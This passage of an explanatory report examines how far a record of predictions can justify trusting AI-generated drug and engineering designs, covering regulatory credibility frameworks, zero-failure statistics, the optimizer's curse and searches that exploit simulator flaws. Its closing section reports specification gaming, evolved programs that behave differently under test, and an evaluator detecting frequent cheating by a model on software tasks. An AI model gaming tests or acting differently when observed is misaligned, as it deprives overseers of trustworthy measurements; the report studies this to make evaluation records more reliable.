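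If either program predicts that an impurity is mutagenic, an expert can check the prediction, for example by comparing the impurity with similar chemicals that laboratories have tested. The company can also run the Ames test, and a negative result overrides the prediction. If neither the expert review nor the test clears the impurity, the company treats it as a mutagen and generally keeps intake below 1.5 micrograms a day for patients who take the drug for life. ICH associates that level with at most one extra cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime. A few groups of unusually potent chemicals, including nitrosamines, need stricter limits.

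A program can also fail to give a usable answer because its data include nothing like the impurity. ICH does not treat this as a negative result, and the company has to do more work before it can dismiss the concern.

Using two methods helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each program misses 20% of mutagens. If the misses were independent, both programs would miss only 4%. If the programs missed exactly the same chemicals, the figure would stay at 20%. The actual figure is probably in between, because the rules and the statistical models are based partly on the same published tests.

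The waiver covers impurities but not the drug molecule itself. Under a separate ICH guideline, a company normally tests in the laboratory whether a new small-molecule drug causes mutations before starting human trials. If both programs predicted no mutations, a trace of leftover reagent in a tablet of the AI-generated kidney drug might not need an Ames test, but the drug itself still would.

### How regulators judge a model's credibility

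The cases above have their own rules, but companies also propose models that no specific rules cover. To assess these, regulators have adapted an approach from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME's 2018 standard, V&V 40, covers computational models of medical devices, and the FDA recognises it for that purpose. Under this approach, the evidence a model needs depends on how the company will use it, so a model that is good enough for one decision can be inadequate for another.

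The company first states the question it wants to answer and the context of use, meaning the model's precise role in answering it. It then rates the model's influence (the weight of its output compared with the other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision (the harm that could follow). Together these ratings determine the model risk, and a higher risk calls for stronger evidence.

FDA uses the same concepts in its draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in regulatory decisions. It was the agency's first guidance on AI in drug development, and it followed more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016, according to FDA (2025). The draft has seven steps:

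1. Define the question.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

Two invented cases in the draft illustrate the first three steps. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so all participants in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. The model alone would decide who leaves, so its influence is high. The consequence of a mistake is also high, because a participant could have the reaction far from treatment. FDA rates the model risk as high.

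In the other case, an AI system examines images of every vial of an injectable drug to check that each contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and the model risk medium. If the manufacturer wanted to drop the sample measurements because the AI system had been accurate so far, the model's influence would rise, and the FDA would expect stronger evidence than when the system only supplemented those measurements.

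In the fourth step, the sponsor writes a plan that describes the model, the data behind it and the criteria for acceptable performance, which should be stricter for high-risk models. The FDA encourages sponsors to discuss the risk rating and the plan with its staff before carrying out the plan. If the evidence is too weak, the sponsor can collect more or reduce the model's role by adding other types of evidence.

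ICH's guideline M15 applies the approach to drug-development models in general, including PBPK models and machine learning, and is further along than the FDA's AI draft. ICH endorsed it in January 2026, and the EMA's scientific committee adopted it on 23 January, according to the EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026). The FDA's version, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), became final in June but is not legally binding.

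A company that follows M15 also rates the model's impact, which is how far the proposed use departs from what regulators normally require. Replacing a customary trial would therefore draw attention even if the model risk were low. FDA recommends that companies write down the criteria before they see the data or run the analysis. It encourages them to compare the model with independent data, which it says can be essential for some uses. It sets no general accuracy threshold, and it leaves room for judgement when the influence and the consequence have different ratings. The higher rating may then determine the model risk, but the company has to explain its choice. ICH's *Module 1* (July 2026), a worked example for trainers and reviewers, covers adding a fixed dose for a drug whose approved dose depends on body weight.

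The EMA and the FDA also agreed on ten principles for AI in January 2026. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) calls for validation in proportion to risk, traceable data and periodic re-evaluation once a system is in use. It also says performance assessments should cover the complete system, including how people work with the AI. An accurate model can still lead to bad decisions if its users trust it outside its context of use. The principles are a starting point for later standards and contain no numerical limits.

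If the FDA accepts a method in one application, it may not accept it in the next. The agency keeps a database of cases in which it has reviewed alternatives to animal tests, including computer models. According to National Law Review, the FDA cautions there that having reviewed a method before does not mean it has approved the method for general use, because its conclusion may depend on the product, the endpoint and the rest of the data.

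### What the accepted cases have in common

| | Tablet correlation | Simcyp qualification | Impurity screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Will the changed tablet give similar blood levels? | How much will one drug raise exposure to another? | Is the impurity likely to cause mutations? |
| Measured outcome | Blood levels in volunteers | Blood levels in volunteers | Ames test results |
| Error limit | 10% on average, 15% for any one version | Usually a factor of 1.25 for models of individual drugs | No numerical limit, but both programs must be negative |
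| Validity domain | The same product and release mechanism, within the range studied | Named enzymes and mechanisms, healthy Caucasian adults, one program version | Structures that both programs cover |

Each question is narrow enough for researchers to measure the answer in a laboratory or a short study with volunteers, so they can collect enough results to learn where the predictions work. The error limits are less uniform, and the tablet correlation has the clearest ones. For impurities, ICH relies on agreement between two methods and sets no maximum share of mutagens that the methods may miss.

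The generator's prediction about the kidney drug's target protein is quick to check, so the company would gain little by replacing that test. The prediction that a daily tablet puts enough drug into the blood still needs a first human trial, but once the company has those measurements, models could replace some later studies of changed tablets and drug interactions. Models can't replace the trial for the third prediction, that the drug will delay patients' need for dialysis, in the same way. Researchers would need many similar drugs with both a prediction and a completed trial to establish an error limit and a validity domain for it. A drug that blocks a new target may have no similar predecessors.

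The generator does not appear in any of these rules. The tablet correlation applies to a particular tablet, and Simcyp's qualification applies to a version of a simulation program. To get credit for a generator's record, its developers would have to propose a question, a measured outcome, an error limit and a validity domain for its predictions, and then persuade a regulator to accept them.

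## How much safety can a record of predictions prove?

The error limits that regulators set for slow-release tablets and aircraft seats mostly concern how accurate a method's predictions usually are. A manufacturer that wants to use new designs without outside review has to support the claim that serious defects are rare, and a record that is good evidence of usual accuracy can be almost no evidence of this.

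### Typical errors and rare defects

Suppose a manufacturer has tested 30 brackets designed by one AI generator to failure, and the predicted failure loads were wrong by 5% on average. It wants to use 10,000 new brackets from the same generator. Each must carry 20 kN and has a predicted failure load of 26 kN. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an average error of 5% means a standard deviation of about 6.3%. The largest overestimate among the 10,000 brackets would be about 24%, and even that bracket would hold 21 kN.

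But 30 tests can't show that the errors follow a bell curve so far from the average. Suppose one design in 200 has a sharp corner that halves its strength. The chance that none of the 30 tested brackets has the flaw is 0.995³⁰, or 86%, so the manufacturer would probably have the same record. Among the 10,000 new brackets, about 50 would break at around 13 kN.

A longer record of predictions doesn't help much if people look only at the average error. If the predictions for five flawed brackets out of 1,000 tested were each off by 100%, the average error would rise only from 5% to 5.5%. Engineers have to count the failures to learn about rare defects.

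### What a record without failures shows

Suppose that a fraction *p* of a generator's designs are defective and that engineers test *k* of them, chosen independently. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which is small if *p* is large. The engineers pick a small probability δ and calculate the value of *p* at which a clean record would have exactly that probability:

(1 − *p*)ᵏ = δ, so *p* = 1 − δ^(1/*k*) ≈ ln(1/δ) / *k*.

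They can claim, with confidence 1 − δ, that the failure rate is below this value. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests without a failure. If all 30 brackets held their required load, the failure rate could be as high as 9.5%, or 950 of the 10,000 new brackets. To show that the rate is below 1%, the manufacturer needs 299 tests without a failure, and for 0.1% it needs 2,995, as Tan calculates.

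Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 cases if none fail, and 473 if one does. The record of brackets A, B and C includes one failure, because C broke below 20 kN. At the same confidence level, those three tests cannot rule out a failure rate of 86%.

Here, 95% confidence means that if the rate were above the limit, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit.

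The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and that nobody has left out failures. If a manufacturer breaks 299 slightly different versions of one flat bracket, the later tests largely repeat the earlier ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares an assessor who assumes independence with a cautious one who doubts it. At first, they are about equally confident. As tests without failures accumulate, the assessor who assumes independence becomes almost certain that the software is reliable enough. The cautious assessor's confidence grows more slowly, reaches a maximum and then falls, likely because a very long run of successes could also mean that the tests keep repeating one another.

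### A billion flight hours and a trial of 3,000 people

The same formula applies to hours of operation if the chance of failure per hour is constant. To show directly that a catastrophic condition occurs less than once in a billion flight hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours in which the condition never occurred. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many.

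The requirement is not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that if a system just meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The fleet would fly 90 million hours in that time, and many of the aircraft would then be close to retirement. If no such failure occurred, the record would show only that the rate is below about one in 30 million hours, which is more than 30 times the limit.

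A generator's record usually counts designs, not flight hours. Even 2,995 successful bracket designs would only support a claim about the share of designs that are defective. The manufacturer would need other evidence of how often a bracket fails in service.

If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take it has about a 74% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of missing the harm. If half of the 3,000 take a placebo instead, the chance rises to 86%. If all 3,000 took the drug and none suffered the harm, the sponsor could claim at 95% confidence only that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, which would allow up to 1,000 cases among a million later patients. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case at the actual rate of one in 10,000, the sponsor would need about 30,000 people on the drug, and one case might not be enough to show that the drug was the cause.

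### Two papers from 1993

Engineers have looked for ways to avoid such long tests. Two papers from 1993 examined the main alternatives for software and concluded that none was sufficient. Littlewood and Strigini note that the argument also applies to other complex designs.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli first consider testing a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take ten billion hours on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

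Another approach is to correct each error as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli apply this to a program from an earlier experiment. The program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one error and on fewer than 0.1% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, it would meet the requirement after 23 corrections. But the later errors appear so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Littlewood and Strigini report the same diminishing returns for a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

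Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit is hard to verify. If three teams each write a version of a program and the computer takes a majority vote, one faulty version does no harm. If each version fails on one execution in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three executions in a trillion. But engineers can't confirm independence without observing joint failures, which are as rare as the failures they set out to measure. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, independence implies a joint failure about once in ten billion hours, but the true rate is once in ten million. A 100-year test would probably not reveal the discrepancy. Knight and Leveson were able to check the assumption for 27 versions of a program, which they ran on a million inputs. They found far more coincident errors than independence would produce.

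Butler and Finelli describe one exception. If a system receives only one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. The amount of testing needed therefore depends more on how many situations a design must handle than on how long it will be in use. They add that real-time systems such as flight controls are not like this, and that someone has to determine whether each answer is correct.

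Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem through what an observer may reasonably believe. If software has run for 1,000 hours without failure and the observer knows nothing else about it, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. They also consider the argument closest to the case for a generator, that a development method deserves trust because its past products succeeded. If all *n* products have met the requirement, and the observer started out ignorant of the method's success rate, the probability that the next one does is

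(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

After 30 successes, the estimated probability that the next product meets the requirement is 31/32, which leaves about a 3% chance that it fails. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic. The estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, but there is no accepted measure of similarity between two programs. It also assumes that we know the old products succeeded. If success means a failure rate below one per billion hours, a few years of service can't establish that a product succeeded.

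Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that the basic message of their first paper still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was now whether the simulation and the program that judges its results could be trusted. They also explained that the limit on what can be claimed depends on the system and the available evidence, rejecting a common reading of that paper that no system can justify a claim beyond some fixed number, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

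Designers can also reduce what the record has to prove. The 1993 paper cites British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needs separate protection as well. By the zero-failure formula, about 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure, and testing at that scale is feasible for many systems.

### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

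Testing is rarely the only evidence of safety. Engineers may also have analysed the design, verified its simplest safety functions and seen similar products succeed. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with operating experience. The assessor assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test, then updates them with the results. But few people can justify a probability for every possible rate, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on those initial probabilities.

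In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain goal. The method then finds which set of initial probabilities consistent with this belief gives the least favourable answer.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. They want to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, whose rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Let *p* be this rate, *ε* the developers' goal, and *θ* the prior confidence that the car meets the goal. If the car has driven *n* miles without a fatality, the least favourable case puts the car either exactly at the goal or only just above the human rate. The confidence in the claim is then

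*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

The goal in their example is a car 100 times safer than human drivers.

| Belief before road testing | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| None (the standard zero-failure calculation) | 275 million |
| 90% confidence that the car meets the goal | 69 million |
| 10% confidence that the car meets the goal | 476 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the required mileage to a quarter of what the standard calculation gives, while weak prior evidence raises it above that. The figures assume that every mile carries the same independent risk and that neither the car nor its surroundings change. No amount of driving without a fatality can justify a claim stronger than the original goal. A fatality also raises the required mileage. After one death, the method requires 3.88 billion miles to support a stricter claim of about 4 deaths per billion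 miles, whereas a Bayesian who started by treating all rates as equally likely would need 1.15 billion.

In the aircraft example, the same 90% confidence in a goal 100 times better than the limit would shorten the test from 1,000 years to about 250. That is still too long for a test programme to verify the strictest aviation requirement.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90% prior confidence on verification of the car's relatively simple safety subsystems, simulation, and the history of similar systems that passed similar checks. An independent reviewer examines much of this evidence. If a manufacturer stopped the review because the record was good, it would lose part of its justification for the prior confidence that made a short record sufficient.

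### Certification in stages

The same reasoning may explain why authorities can reasonably approve aircraft software after flight tests that are far too short to demonstrate the required failure rate. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that the development standards mainly give certifiers confidence that the software contains no dangerous error at all. If *P* is the probability of this, and faulty software fails on each flight with probability *q*, the chance of *n* flights without a failure is

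*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The probability that the software never fails dangerously is at least *P*, the probability that it has no dangerous error, no matter how many flights there are. If certifiers are justifiably 99% sure that it has no such error, they can be at least 99% sure that it will never fail dangerously.

Test flights matter in case the software does have an error. About 1,000 of them can't support a prediction for the hundreds of millions of flights that an aircraft type may make, but they might support one for the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they support a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how to plan the roll-out of a new system this way so that the risk stays acceptable at each stage. *Conservative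 Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities for this kind of prediction.

The theory's weak point is its lack of good estimates of *P*. Without them, the theory fits current practice but does not show that the practice achieves the required safety. Rushby and colleagues proposed experiments to estimate *P*, for example by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a group of objectives would ever fail because of a flawed requirement. *P* would be even harder to estimate for a new AI generator, because its software would have no long service history.

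### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Changing a product weakens the evidence gathered before the change. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality before its developers update it. If the developers were certain that the new version was at least as safe, they could count all the old miles. They would need about 19 million more miles with the new version if they were 99% confident, and about 170 million if they were 80% confident.

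The last figure is more than the old version needed, even though the developers believe the new one is probably safer. The strong prior evidence concerned the old version, and only the 80% belief links the two. A very long clean record for the old version can even make things worse, because it raises the possibility that the old version was exceptionally safe and the update made it less safe.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes in its survey of recent work that old evidence can help when new evidence is scarce. But the benefit may level off. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle completes 200 scenarios without failure in new conditions. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises the conservative confidence from 84% to 90%, and further old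 scenarios add almost nothing. A manufacturer whose generator changes every few months might therefore have a long record but little usable evidence about the current version.

### Tan's conditions for admitting designs by statistics

For some AI-generated work, engineers can determine whether a sample is correct, but checking every item that way is impractical. Tan's framework allows them to use an acceptance gate, a rule that admits or rejects each design based on defined checks. For seat brackets, the gate might admit any design with a predicted failure load of at least 24 kN. The engineers calibrate the gate by breaking a sample of brackets. If they meet several conditions that Tan sets, they may then rely on the gate for new brackets without breaking those.

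The engineers must specify a recurring population of cases, such as four-bolt aluminium brackets for economy seats within a stated range of loads. The sample must represent later cases, and the engineers must watch for changes in the mix. A sample of flat brackets would provide little evidence about a year in which customers ordered mostly branching ones.

The generator version must stay fixed. If the supplier changes the model or its settings in a way that matters, the engineers have to calibrate the gate again.

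The engineers also need trusted reference labels, which are reliable judgements of whether each sampled design meets the requirement. A properly conducted test to failure would provide one for the bracket's strength. Agreement between several AI models isn't enough, because the models may share the same mistake. The gate can use that agreement as one of its checks, but the engineers still have to compare it with trusted results.

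Finally, the engineers measure the error among the designs that the gate admits. Suppose the generator produces 1,000 brackets and the gate admits 100, of which 10 are defective. Those 10 are only 1% of all the brackets, but a customer who receives an admitted bracket has a 10% chance of getting a defective one. Tan also requires the gate to admit a minimum share of designs, since a gate that rejected everything would never make an error. If the gate admits 60%, the manufacturer must generate about 500 brackets to obtain the 299 admitted ones needed for a 1% claim. The figure of 299 holds only if the engineers fix the 24 kN threshold before they see the results. If they choose the threshold that makes the sample look best, they need a different calculation.

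A gate that meets its target may still be worse than the process it replaces. Tan's comparison adds the gate's error rate to the share of admitted designs that pass the written check but miss its purpose. If the total is no higher than the old process's error rate on the same designs, the gate does at least as well, provided that people handle the rejected designs as well as before. The comparison has to use the same designs because a gate may admit mostly easy cases. If engineers get 3% of all brackets wrong but only 0.2% of the simple ones, a gate that admits simple brackets must match the 0.2%. Showing that it does takes about 1,500 cases without an error, even if the written check captures the requirement perfectly.

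### Why a one-off design does not qualify

A manufacturer that orders hundreds of similar brackets a year could perhaps meet these conditions. The designer of a new airliner's trim system could not, because there are not enough similar trim systems to provide 299 independent cases. The kidney drug has the same problem if it blocks a protein that no earlier drug has blocked.

Even if the manufacturer uses a broader population, an engineer still has to judge whether it is the right one, because statistics can't determine that. The branching bracket could count as one of "all brackets from this generator", for which the manufacturer might have 500 successes, or as one of "all branching brackets", for which it has none. The formula gives a failure rate below 0.6% in the first case and no useful limit in the second.

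Conservative Bayesian inference can still assign a probability to a one-off design, because it treats probability as a degree of belief that the assessor must justify. Tan chooses not to use such beliefs to extend a statistical guarantee to a single decision. His trial on a wing spar used no statistical gate. For one-off work, his framework relies on exact checks, established calculation tools and the judgement of an authorised person.

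## Why might a good record mislead when an AI produces the designs?

A record without failures is evidence about later designs only if the recorded designs represent them. An AI generator makes this harder to ensure because it can propose thousands of candidates, and its users tend to choose those with the best predicted performance. Even if every entry in the record is accurate, the next design can be much weaker than predicted.

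### Choosing the best of many candidates

Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 brackets whose true failure loads average 20 kN, with a standard deviation of 1 kN. A model predicts each failure load with errors that average zero and also have a standard deviation of 1 kN. Engineers have checked the model on hundreds of ordinary brackets, so they know it has no overall bias. They build the bracket with the highest predicted failure load.

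That candidate is probably a strong design whose strength the model overestimated. Each prediction is the true load plus an independent error, so the predictions have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 kN. If the true loads and the errors both follow bell curves, the highest of 1,000 predictions is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 24.6 kN. Since the true loads and the errors vary equally, on average half of that 4.6 kN lead comes from error, and the bracket holds about 22.3 kN. If the seat needs 24 kN, only about one in a hundred candidates chosen this way is strong enough.

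The gap widens as the generator proposes more candidates. Here *s* is the standard deviation of both the true loads and the errors, which is 1 kN in this example.

| Candidates | Winner's predicted lead over the average | Winner's real lead | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2*s* | 1.1*s* | 1.1*s* |
| 100 | 3.5*s* | 1.8*s* | 1.8*s* |
| 1,000 | 4.6*s* | 2.3*s* | 2.3*s* |
| 10,000 | 5.4*s* | 2.7*s* | 2.7*s* |

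The search is still worthwhile because the design selected from 10,000 candidates is better than the one selected from 10, but its predicted performance is also further from its actual performance.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse and showed that it can be substantial even with few options. If someone chooses among three equally good options, the true value of the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for that case because of a simulation error (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

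As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The engineers move each prediction towards the average of the candidates:

adjusted lead = predicted lead × *V*_true / (*V*_true + *V*_error),

where *V* is the square of the standard deviation. For the bracket, this halves the lead and gives the correct 22.3 kN. But the engineers have to know how much the candidates really differ. If they wrongly believe that the true loads have a standard deviation of 2 kN, they keep 80% of the lead and expect 23.7 kN, which is still 1.4 kN too high. The formula also assumes that the errors are equally large for every candidate. If the model is less accurate for strange shapes, strange shapes will win more often than they deserve.

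The engineers can avoid these assumptions by breaking a sample of winners, in line with Tan's rule for acceptance gates.

### Designs that exploit a flaw in the simulator

Besides making random errors, a simulator may be badly wrong about a few unusual designs, and an automatic search tends to find those designs if the error gives them high scores.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' accounts of evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary designs and keep the best. In one account, Robert Feldt used such an algorithm in 1997 to develop software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search, but solutions that scored nearly perfectly appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They braked so violently that the calculated force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to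 zero, so the simulator scored them as if they had applied no force.

A prediction record might not have exposed the flaw, which affected only designs that no sensible engineer would have tried. If Feldt had compared the simulator with 100 real landings, every force would have been in the normal range, and the predictions could have matched well.

Researchers usually respond by correcting the simulator and searching again. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a search for solar structures guided by a language model. The first runs scored extremely high, partly because some designs had tiers that floated in the air and partly because the optics simulator used coarse steps. A human expert and an AI coding agent examined the results, changed the simulator or the scoring rule, and repeated the search.

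This removes only the flaws that somebody recognises. In one case Lehman and colleagues report, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm placed all the atoms on a single point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next search produced a result that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. A floating tier is easy to see, but a bracket whose predicted strength comes from a modelling error at one corner might look normal.

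Another approach is to limit the search to designs for which the model is reliable. Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, optimised a small glider's wing together with its flight controls. To save time, they used NeuralFoil, a neural network that imitates the aerodynamics program XFoil and gives a confidence score for each prediction. They allowed only wings that scored at least 0.6 in conditions near the glider's planned path. They then repeated the short-landing task without this limit.

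| | With the confidence limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted landing cost (lower is better) | 192 | 160 |
| Model's confidence | 0.97 | Nearly zero |
| Median error compared with XFoil | 3.5% | 13%, where XFoil gave an answer |

Without the limit, the predicted result was 17% better, but the wing's upper surface crossed its lower surface, and XFoil failed to reach a solution at 92% of the conditions near the flight path. The limit helped, but the confidence figure comes from the same network as the predictions. The figure also can't reveal a flaw in XFoil itself, because NeuralFoil was trained on XFoil's results.

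Some favourable evidence calls for the same caution. In one aerofoil task in *ShapeBench* (2026), a benchmark for aerodynamic optimisation, a neural network evaluated designs during the search. When XFoil recalculated the designs from the four best methods, its results differed from the network's by no more than 0.50%. The search had evidently not exploited errors specific to the network, but it could still have exploited errors that the network shares with XFoil.

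Testing the design in a second model with different physics is a stronger check. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes a stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open, which a language-model agent redesigned using a limited number of simulations. A more detailed model that the agent had never used then simulated the stent's full deployment. In that model, the new stent was strained 14% less than the original, and its most damaged spot had 63% less damage. This is good evidence that the improvement did not come from a quirk of the first model. However, both results come from simulations, and the two models could share a wrong assumption about the metal.

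### Designs outside the validity domain

A design can also be too unfamiliar for the model, even if it doesn't exploit a particular flaw. Two studies from November 2026 measured how much unfamiliar shapes matter for neural networks that predict air flow, but their results differed.

In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) took five models trained on variations of one car and tested them on four other sets of vehicles, including SUVs and simplified test bodies. On the original car, the two best models had pressure errors of about 0.04, relative to the size of the true pressures. On the other vehicles, their errors ranged from 0.73 to 1.27, where predicting zero pressure everywhere would give an error of 1. Besides having different shapes, each set also came from a different simulation set-up and different flow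 conditions.

In *AeroZoo*, Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) separated some of these causes. They used one method to generate 3,815 flow problems, with seven families of shapes and eight kinds of surroundings, such as an open box, a tunnel or a box with two air inlets. When they left a whole family of shapes out of the training data, the best model's error on that family hardly changed, but its error rose by a factor of 3.8 to 8.4 when they left out certain surroundings or arrangements of inlets and outlets. In unfamiliar surroundings, the model did worse than a guess that the air flows evenly everywhere.

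How strange a design looks is therefore a poor guide to whether it lies outside the validity domain. The best AeroZoo model had learned from many kinds of shape and could handle a new kind. Similarly, a model might correctly predict the strength of an odd-looking bracket but fail on an ordinary one bolted to a more flexible floor.

A simple measure of similarity may also fail to predict where earlier training will help. Nerrise and colleagues calculated how far each set of shapes was from the original cars and found that the SUVs were closer than the simplified bodies. Yet when they adapted the models to each set, the earlier training helped in only 5 of 15 comparisons for the SUVs, no more often than for one of the more distant sets.

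Retraining a model on new designs reduces its error on them but can increase its error on the old ones, so its earlier record may no longer apply. Retraining one model on ten simulations of different production-style cars cut its error on those cars from 1.02 to about 0.20 but raised its error on the original cars from 0.042 to 0.350. When Nerrise and colleagues mixed suitable old simulations into the retraining, the error on the original cars rose only to 0.096, still more than double its starting value. A manufacturer that retrained its strength model for branching brackets would therefore have to check it again on flat brackets.

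Both studies compared the networks with conventional simulations, which have their own errors on new designs. At a 2016 panel, the Gulfstream engineer Clay Harden said that companies design whole aircraft by simulation and expect later tests to show only small differences, but that "we are often wrong" (Godofsky, 2016, *Aircraft Designs Test the Limits of Regulation, CFD Software Simulation*).

### Errors that cancel

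A prediction can be right because two mistakes offset each other. Pradeep Raj, a retired Lockheed Martin programme director, gives an example from the early 1960s in his 2019 lecture *Reflections on the Effectiveness of Applied Computational Aerodynamics for Aircraft Design*. Engineers used wind-tunnel tests to predict the cruise drag of the C-141, a military transport. The flight data agreed to within one count, a difference of 0.0001 in the drag coefficient.

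According to Raj, the engineers underestimated the minimum profile drag, which comes mainly from friction and the shape of the aircraft, and overestimated the compressibility drag, which appears near the speed of sound. In 1997, a Defense Department team asked whether better wind-tunnel techniques and computer simulation would improve the prediction. The team concluded that these methods would eliminate the error in the compressibility drag but leave the predicted profile drag about eight counts too low. With only the compressibility error corrected, the predicted total drag would have been 3.5% too low. Raj puts the resulting extra fuel cost at $688 million over the fleet's life, in 1996 dollars.

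The errors didn't cancel for the C-5, a larger transport from the mid-1960s. Engineers again overestimated the compressibility drag, and this time the predicted total was 2.5% too high. A record of only the C-141's total drag would have looked almost perfect and given no warning of this.

The obvious remedy is to record the parts of a prediction as well as the total. For the branching bracket, engineers would measure the strain in each branch and compare it with the model's prediction, even if the bracket broke at the predicted load. This takes more instruments and time, and errors can still cancel out within each part. Engineers must also decide beforehand which parts matter, which is difficult if a neural network predicts the failure load directly from the shape without calculating strains.

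### Missing failures and gamed tests

The people who keep a record can distort it by leaving out results. Suppose a manufacturer breaks 60 brackets and four of them fail below the required load. Someone blames faulty specimens and removes those four results from the record. The remaining 56 appear to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 5%. All 60 results together support a limit of about 15%. The manufacturer may honestly believe the specimens were faulty, since people tend to look harder for excuses when a test goes badly.

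A record can also credit the generator with somebody else's work. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how researchers trained AI agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The scores rose as expected, but when the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents left the area in which they had control, and the game's own competent software took over and won. Similarly, if an engineer thickened every weak-looking rib before the test, the record would reflect the combined work of the generator and the engineer. It would be misleading once the engineer stopped checking.

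A system under selection can even come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. In one case collected by Lehman and colleagues, Charles Ofria was studying self-copying computer programs. He measured each new variant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs in the main environment eventually sped up anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the surviving programs stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria made the inputs random, but variants that used their faster methods only some of the time could still pass. He solved the problem by measuring the programs in the main environment. For brackets, the equivalent would be to test parts from normal production as well as specimens made for the test.

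Current AI models can also make a measurement hard to interpret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested in the same way. According to R&D World, the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

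| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They concern programming tasks, not the strength of brackets, but the choice of scoring rule changed the result more than twentyfold. A prediction record also needs scoring rules, which the manufacturer should set before the tests, although even then they help only with cheating that somebody detects.

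### Blind predictions, registers and outside measurement

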